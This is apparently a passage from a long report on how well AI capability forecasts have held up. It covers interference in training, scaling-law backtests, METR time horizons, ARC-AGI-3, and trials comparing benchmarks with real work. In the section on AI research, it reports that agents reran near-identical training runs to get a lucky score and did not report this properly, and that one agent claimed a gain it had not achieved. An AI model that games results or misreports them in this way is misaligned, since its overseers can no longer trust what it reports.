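Nguyen and colleagues' results are good evidence that a larger model can still suffer from this kind of interference, but weak evidence for their conclusion that larger models tend to lose more coverage. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more than the smaller model on three of the four tests, but it gained on AIME 2024, and its average loss over all four was 3.9 points, compared with 4.5 for the smaller model. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

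The interference comes from updates that affect more than one problem. When the model trains on one attempt, the log-probability of a solution to another problem changes by approximately

learning rate × similarity of the two gradients × advantage,

where the advantage is positive for attempts that training rewards and negative for those it discourages. If the gradients point in opposite directions, rewarding a solution to the first problem makes the solution to the second less likely.

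Easy problems have more influence because the model learns only from its own attempts. Suppose it makes eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the model will almost certainly find a correct solution and learn from it. If the chance is 1%, all eight attempts will fail 92% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from that problem. Updates from the easy problems will still change its chance of solving the hard one.

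On Minerva, for instance, the Qwen models could reason in either code or ordinary language. Training made them use ordinary language more and more because it worked better on the training problems, even though code had worked better on Minerva.

This fits with the pretraining result because in pretraining, the rare task appears in the data whether or not the model can do it, and a larger model has room to keep what it learns. In reinforcement learning, extra room does not help if the model never produces a correct solution to learn from. The two studies also measured different things. Huang and colleagues tested whether models acquired a new task, and Nguyen and colleagues tested whether they kept solutions they could already find.

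A change in the training method can reduce the damage. Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting its earlier solutions. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model had higher coverage on all four tests than it had before, and its single-attempt accuracy was close to that of the standard method. A forecast based on one reinforcement learning method may therefore get even the direction of the change wrong for another.

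Training on several subjects at once can either help or hurt. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model did worse when trained on mathematics, code, chat and instruction following together than when trained on each separately. The gap was clear in every subject except code, where it was smaller. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found more transfer than interference in mathematics. On the 30 AIME 2025 problems, a model trained on several subjects did better than one trained only on mathematics in 16 cases, worse in 11 and the same in 3. Chance alone would often produce a split like this, but the result shows how a small change in the average score can hide larger gains and losses on individual problems.

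### Interference when a model is in use

The parts of an agent's scaffold can also interfere with each other, even when the model stays the same. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested five common parts: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, in which the agent reviews its own progress. Liu ran all 32 combinations on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

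With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an agent with only tools scored 0.284 and one with all five parts scored 0.210. Over ten repeated runs, the averages were 0.233 and 0.177. Liu calls it interference whenever adding a part lowers the score, which includes parts that would do harm on their own. The published scores also allow us to calculate the interaction between tools and reflection:

| Scaffold | 8B model | 70B model |
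|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.047 | 0.101 |
| Reflection only | 0.050 | 0.079 |
| Tools only | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Both | 0.212 | 0.441 |
| Interaction | −0.075 | +0.094 |

A developer who tested only the smaller model would have left reflection out of an agent that benefited from it. However, these figures come from single runs, and scores in the repeated runs typically varied by 0.03 to 0.04. The 70-billion-parameter model has no repeated runs, so the reversal may be partly noise.

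Liu found that adding up the separate effects of the five parts explains 91.6% of the variation between scaffolds on the smaller model, and concludes that developers can mostly judge each part on its own. But by my calculation from the published scores, having tools alone explains about 86% of the variation, partly because agents without tools also lacked the command for submitting an answer. The additive formula's fit is therefore weak evidence of how the other four parts combine.

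Knowing how each pair of capabilities interacts may not be enough to predict how a larger combination will perform. Adding structured reasoning to tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212. If only pairs interacted, an agent with all three would have scored 0.097, but it scored 0.271. The size of the three-way interaction is very uncertain, with a 95% range from almost zero to 0.35, and the effect nearly disappeared on GSM8K.

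Information in the prompt can interfere too. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) gave models libraries of 5 to 200 skills, which are written instructions for particular jobs. The models reliably chose the right skill until the library reached a certain size, and then their accuracy dropped sharply. Similar skills caused more confusion than a large number of distinct ones, and sorting the skills into categories helped. A test with ten skills would therefore be a poor predictor of how well an agent chooses among a hundred.

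*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many facts of the form "this person has this task" a model can hold before its recall falls halfway to chance. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, this number grew roughly as the 0.82 power of model size, so a model twice as large could hold about 1.8 times as many facts. But in a wider set of models, one older family showed almost no improvement between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for every training recipe.

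### Composition or chemistry?

Causes that interact still compose, rather than combining "chemically" in Mill's sense, if one rule that includes the interaction correctly predicts combinations that nobody used to fit it. Mixtures of languages and of data types come close to meeting this test, at least for loss and at the sizes that researchers have tested. The ability to do a rare task appears suddenly, like a planet's escape from its orbit, but the same ranking rule holds throughout, and someone who knew the frequencies and strengths could calculate when the ability would appear.

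For now, the result of reinforcement learning on several subjects together seems hard to predict from separate runs on each subject. What a model learns from one problem depends on which others it can already solve, and that changes throughout training. A law that predicts the combined result may exist, but nobody has found one. The parts of the three-part scaffold may also interact in ways that are hard to predict from testing each part alone, but we need more runs to tell.

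To find out which kind of combination they have, researchers could measure the interaction between two ingredients at several model sizes, keeping the amount of each ingredient fixed and filling the rest with neutral data. They would then choose a rule for the interaction and register predictions for a larger model and for a combination with a third ingredient.

Suppose the interaction is −12 points in the smallest model, −6 in one ten times larger and −3 in one a hundred times larger. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in size, it will be about −1.5 in a model a thousand times larger than the smallest. A result close to that would support composition with a shrinking interaction. If the result were +10 in several runs, the rule would have failed, and researchers would have to study the larger combination directly.

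Measuring how two ingredients interact takes many runs. Each interaction depends on four scores: with neither ingredient, with each one alone and with both. If these scores have independent errors of the same size, the error in the interaction is twice the error in one score. Researchers would need four runs for each score, or 16 in all, to measure the interaction as precisely as one run measures a score. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 32 with five ingredients to 1,024 with ten, so for most models researchers could test only the pairs and a sample of larger combinations.

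An experiment that takes less compute could show whether competition is the reason small models lack a capability. Researchers could train the same small model with a larger share of examples of the relevant task. If the model then learns the task, other tasks had been crowding it out, and a larger model might learn it from the original mixture. If the model still fails, the obstacle may be something else, such as too few layers for the necessary steps.

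## How well have predictions held up as models and training methods changed?

Most of the experiments described so far keep the training recipe fixed, but frontier developers change theirs with almost every model. Since late 2024, they have put much more effort into reinforcement learning and into models that reason at length before they answer. A forecast fitted to last year's models therefore applies an empirical law outside the conditions in which it was observed, which Mill thought unsafe. Researchers can test how well such forecasts hold up with a backtest, fitting a formula to older models and checking it on newer ones. They can also compare forecasts published in advance with what happened.

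### Upper limits on scores after post-training

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a backtest on thousands of models with public weights. They asked what score a developer could hope to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. Models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently, so for each amount of compute the researchers estimated the score that 98% of models stay below, rather than the average. This score is close to the best that current methods achieve, but a few outliers can't distort it.

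They fitted an S-curve for this limit on each of six benchmarks. To make the curve run along the top of the data instead of through the middle, they counted a score above the curve 49 times as much as a score the same distance below it. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated limit was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions; 54% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics; and 42% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

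The researchers then sorted the models into four periods, ending in June, September and December 2024 and March 2025. They fitted the curve to each period and tested it on the next. If the limit still holds, 98% of the newer models should fall below it. The coverage error is the difference between 98% and the actual share. On four of the six benchmarks, this error stayed within 2 percentage points. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many newer models exceeded the old limit.

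Coverage is a weak test of the curve's accuracy. If every new model fell far below the curve, coverage would be 100% and the error would be only 2 points, so coverage alone can't show that the curve is much too high. An error of 2 points in the other direction means that twice as many models beat the curve as should have. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve was off by 2.2 points, but a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6.

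Zhang and colleagues also tested each curve only at amounts of compute that both periods covered, to avoid extrapolating. Their main result therefore supports predicting next quarter's limit at 10²⁴ FLOPs from this quarter's limit at the same compute. It provides little evidence about a model with ten times as much compute.

A longer check used about 2,400 other models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including some from families that did not exist when the leaderboard that supplied the original data closed. The old limits mostly held, again with mathematics as the main exception. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated limit for a 13-billion-parameter model rose between the earliest and latest models from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

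The mathematics limit rose mainly at the high end of the compute range. This is compatible with the large gain for 13-billion-parameter models, because a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens uses about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

Post-training is a likely reason for the difference between subjects. On MMLU-Pro, models that have only been pretrained already score close to the limit, but on mathematics and instruction following they score far below it. Better post-training can therefore raise the mathematics limit a great deal with the same pretraining compute. The formula counts only pretraining compute, so it left out the effect of post-training, which grew stronger.

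### Training on the test task

Curves can also shift because developers learn what the tests look like and train models on similar tasks. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt named this problem in *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (2024). If a developer adds thousands of multiple-choice questions to the pretraining text, the resulting model will do better on MMLU than an older model that knows just as much. This is not cheating, and it is different from leaking the test's own questions into the training data.

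One study found that on MMLU and GSM8K, newer models outscored older ones trained with the same compute. Most of this advantage disappeared when all the models were fine-tuned on the same task examples before testing. For example, suppose an older model scores 40% and a newer one 55%, but after identical fine-tuning they score 60% and 61%. Almost all of the original 15-point gap would then have come from the newer model's greater familiarity with the task.

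This kind of training also changes how much compute a model needs before a capability seems to emerge. With more of it, scores began to rise at lower compute, and the sudden jumps gradually faded. Snell's team used this effect deliberately, fine-tuning small models to reveal an approaching capability. For most forecasters, it makes prediction harder, because developers rarely publish how much of their training text resembles the tests. A curve fitted to models with little of this training will predict scores that are too low for models with a lot of it.

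Zhang and colleagues tested whether models released after the AIME 2025 mathematics competition questions became public did better on them than their MATH-500 scores predicted. These models did slightly better, but among 90 models the difference could easily have been due to chance. The comparison also would not detect anything that raised both scores equally, such as general training on competition problems.

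### GPT-4 and the first backtests

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 was the first prominent case of a frontier developer publishing forecasts based on smaller models. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, and also predicted its average score on a set of HumanEval coding problems. The trend reversed on another task, Hindsight Neglect, where the question is, for example, whether someone who took a good bet and lost made the right decision. Earlier models had done worse as they grew because their answers increasingly depended on the bet's outcome, but GPT-4 did very well.

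Epoch AI found a similar contrast that year between averages and single tasks. Its curves predicted more than half of the BIG-Bench tasks to within 10%, but the errors were much larger for a minority of tasks, especially multiple-choice ones. These early tests covered a period when most progress came from larger pretraining runs, so they could not show whether such predictions would hold when developers found another way to improve their models.

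### The February 2025 forecasts for agents

Such a change was already under way when Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted what the best agents would score in January 2026. They first compared six methods for predicting a benchmark score from either a model's training compute or its release date. Some methods predict the score directly with an S-curve, while others first predict a measure of general ability and convert that into a score. One such measure was the first principal component of other benchmark scores, like the one Ruan and colleagues used. The other was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

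The researchers backtested the methods on 38 models by repeatedly fitting each method to earlier releases and predicting the performance of the best later ones. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points, calculated as a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
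| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A model's release date can predict its capabilities better than compute does, because newer models tend to have better training methods as well as more compute, and the date stands in for both. This works only while both keep improving at their usual pace.

For the real forecast, the researchers predicted Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating, because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models. They made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. The lower one assumed a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The higher one used the best publicly reported results.

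Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the outcomes for the same three benchmarks, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. Cybench contains tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine learning problems, on which a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best public agents | Survey median | Best score by end of 2025 |
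|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, the researchers expected agents to match the experts around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents matched them about a year before the central estimate, although this result covers only five of the seven problems and the forecast assumed little elicitation.

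Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted them mostly to models from before the shift towards reasoning. This explains the results on Cybench and RE-Bench well, but not on SWE-bench Verified, where the score was lower than predicted. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario also overestimated progress on that benchmark. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Flawed problems probably don't explain the shortfall, because Epoch AI has found that at least one model has solved 87% of the problems, so the ceiling is higher than 81%.

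Some of the survey's error on Cybench came from misjudging what developers would publish rather than what models could do. Many respondents expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny. Forecasting a published score also requires predicting which tests developers will run and report.

The respondents were fairly realistic about their uncertainty. Of those who gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer, 87% were right about SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, and 70% about Cybench. All the respondents were predicting the same few outcomes, so one unusual year could have made the whole group look overconfident.

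The scaffold mattered about as much as a year or two of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. They forecast that models would reach 90% in March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028 with the simple one.

### METR's time horizons

A benchmark with a fixed set of problems is of little use to forecasters when models fail or solve nearly all of them. METR's time horizon stays useful for longer because its tasks take humans anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human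 time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

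METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes, and estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months.

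We can compare this with what different doubling times would have predicted for September 2026, starting from 50 minutes in March 2025:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon after 18 months |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 hours |
| 4 months | 19 hours |
| 3.6 months | 27 hours |
| Reported | About 40 hours |

Time horizons kept growing exponentially, as METR had assumed, but the growth sped up. The original trend, a doubling every seven months, would have given a horizon about an eighth as long as the reported one. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks.

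Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures and connected it with training methods. The acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and reinforcement learning is therefore easiest to apply. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. While that share is small, a developer can increase it tenfold without greatly increasing the total bill, but this can't go on for long. A tenfold rise each year is the same as a doubling every 3.6 months, so the November figure shows no slowdown so far.

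The horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and that METR had measured human times for just five of those. In May 2026, METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, and the estimate of a working-week horizon depends on them.

Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. If a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, the S-curve has to fall gently to fit those failures, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to a factor of two.

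Multiplying task length by ten also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time humans need, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement, but needed a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose almost in a straight line on the logarithmic scale, so the recent acceleration can't be explained by the flat range.

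Most of these errors hardly change the doubling time. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours become 2, 4 and 8, which is still two doublings. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. A consistent error in those times could still make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best professionals, the longest tasks would look too short and the trend too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

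The trend also applies to a particular kind of work, since most of METR's original tasks are self-contained software problems that a computer can score. The November update added tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

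### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning causes much of the recent progress, forecasters need a scaling law for it. The best-known attempt is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

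score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, C is the compute spent on it, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, M is the compute at which the score is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

Training recipes differed in their ceilings as well as in how fast they approached them, so the leader of a short experiment may lose a long one. Suppose a model starts at 30%. Recipe X has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 hours, while recipe Y has a ceiling of 75% and needs 5,000 hours. With B set to 1, the scores are:

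| Hours of training | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 73% |

A developer who stopped at 1,000 hours would choose X. The developer may be able to see that Y has the higher ceiling by fitting the curve to each recipe, although early scores are only weak evidence of a recipe's ceiling.

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run and accurately predicted the second half. This forecast covered only a doubling of compute within one run. They measured success on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the curve does not predict changes in other abilities. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model can improve at the problems it is trained on while losing the ability to solve others.

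### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest recent case of a near-zero score going out of date. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. In the eight months since March, the odds of success had risen from less than 1 to 99 to more than 2 to 1, a factor of over 230. Using only the scores available in March, a forecaster could not have told whether models would improve this much or stay near zero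 for years.

The same models did far better on an adapted setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reports. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit in its input. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on both at several levels of reasoning effort:

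| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points on the standard setup and made no real difference on the adapted one. Much of this apparently strong interaction between memory and reasoning comes from the ceiling at 100%. On the standard setup, going from medium to maximum effort multiplied the odds of success by about 2.7. Applying the same factor to the adapted setup's 98.4% would give 99.4%, less than a point above the actual score.

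In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at puzzle games even though it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

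So a low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the test setup prevents it from using one. Elicitation does not explain the whole rise here, since the score on the standard setup also rose from under 1% to 70.3%. But a safety team that tested GPT-5.6 Sol only on the standard setup would have underestimated what the model could already do, even before making a forecast.

### Are present capabilities a guide to future ones?

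Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that we should expect cases like this. He accepts that trends are often the better guide for tasks that models can already do to some extent. But he thinks trends are misleading for tasks models cannot do at all, because people tend to imagine the future as a better version of the present. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne predicted that computers would do best at jobs a programmer could spell out in rules. A few years later, others described AI as a cheap source of predictions. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do did not mention programming, mathematics, or answering questions about a text.

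Erdil would instead start from how hard a task is in itself, using the human brain as proof of what is possible. By his estimates, a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ in the first 30 years of life. Developers already have that much compute, and for most tasks they have as much training data as a person sees, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution took at most 10⁴⁵ operations to produce that algorithm, an upper bound he derives from thermodynamics.

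Erdil then assumes that the search for such an algorithm is equally likely to succeed at each tenfold increase in total compute, from what developers have used so far (at most about 10³⁰) up to 10⁴⁵. If total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, that covers 3 of the 15 tenfold increases, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

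This calculation is weak because it assumes that every step is equally likely, which nothing in the biology supports. It also predicts human-level AI in general, whereas a safety team needs to know about a particular ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Erdil does rank abilities, however. He expects AI to match people first where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people especially good algorithms, so scientific reasoning should come before physical skills. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that ranking well.

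The 2025 survey also gives his distinction some support. Agents had already made clear progress on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench, and the median forecasts for these benchmarks ranged from nearly exact to 20 points off. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2% when the survey opened, and early forecasts were about 30% too low. Forecasts made after OpenAI's o3 model scored about 24% were closer, at about 10% too high.

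Trend forecasters can reply that this is a problem with the measure rather than with trends. A straight line through near-zero benchmark scores is a bad forecast, but METR tested linear growth against its time-horizon data and found that exponential growth fitted far better. In March 2025, models failed at week-long tasks, and a score on those tasks alone would have stayed at zero for some time. Because the time horizon was rising steadily on shorter tasks, a forecaster could still estimate when models would be able to do week-long ones, although the estimated date was too late.

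This kind of forecast works only when someone has a series of tasks ranging from those models can do to those they can't. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude, so forecasters can't use the software trend to predict when models will be able to do, say, laboratory work. Where nobody has built such a series, forecasters have to rely on arguments like Erdil's.

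Epoch AI compares Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is probably decades away, with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* who expects it much sooner. Both could expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but they disagree about how much we can infer from a high score about what AI can do outside the test.

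## Do benchmark results predict performance in real work?

Employers and safety teams use benchmark scores to infer what a model can do outside the benchmark. Researchers have checked this inference by giving people and AI agents real tasks in laboratories, software projects and research. Performance has mostly been worse than the test scores suggested. The main exception is mathematics, where high test scores were followed within months by solutions to famous open problems.

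### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether they could also help beginners do laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and all received four hours of training in using chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added partway through, and their safety filters were off.

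Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share who completed the three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts were much too high for both groups. But only nine people finished, so the trial can't show that AI made no difference. A trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten people in the AI group finishing instead of four. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62.

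Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, though they chose this analysis after seeing the results.

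One reason for the gap between test and laboratory results is that the written tests measured only the model, while laboratory results also depended on the person using it. Experts write the test questions in precise terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

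### Experienced software developers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had sixteen experienced developers list 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, although they had expected it to reduce their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%.

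Benchmark results had suggested the opposite, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already solve 62% of SWE-bench Verified with the best public scaffold. But a benchmark credits an agent for every task it solves, as if nobody would otherwise have solved it. In the trial, AI had to improve on what a developer who already knew the project could do alone, and the developer had to check its output.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, although both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

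Records of ordinary work show how much people produce, but they can't isolate the effect of AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an analysis of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Language models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors completed more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. No engineer could do that much unaided, so AI was very probably helping. However, the figure depends on the models' estimates, and it covers people at an AI company working on an AI tool.

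### AI research

Agents had matched human experts on the automatically scored problems in RE-Bench by the end of 2025. Two studies from 2026 tested whether agents could also do research that requires new ideas.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a post-training method and compared the results with a method people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen that method, and each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access.

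On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training considerably. At equal training times, the part that counted as a new method achieved 15% of the gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed a gain in its write-up. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise their score, and neither reported this properly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human method in their training data, came closer but still did not match it. Carrying out the idea was therefore part of the difficulty, along with having it.

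Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and full internet access to write its own paper on each question. The original researchers reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

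The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to those of the original researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both of their papers broke the conference's submission rules. When a reviewer criticised the design of a study, the agents tended to add a caveat instead of running a better study. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes in a repeat of one of the tests.

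The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. That probably did not decide the outcome, because the AI reviewers that the agents consulted also never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. Still, two papers are a small sample, and other AI-written papers have passed review, one at a conference workshop in 2025 and another at a main conference. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

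An agent that can't complete a research project may still speed one up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a November report by METR that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research at Anthropic. This is compatible with the poor results of Kirgis's agents, because people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), and those are the tasks the agents did badly.

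### Office and freelance work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. But on every task, a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

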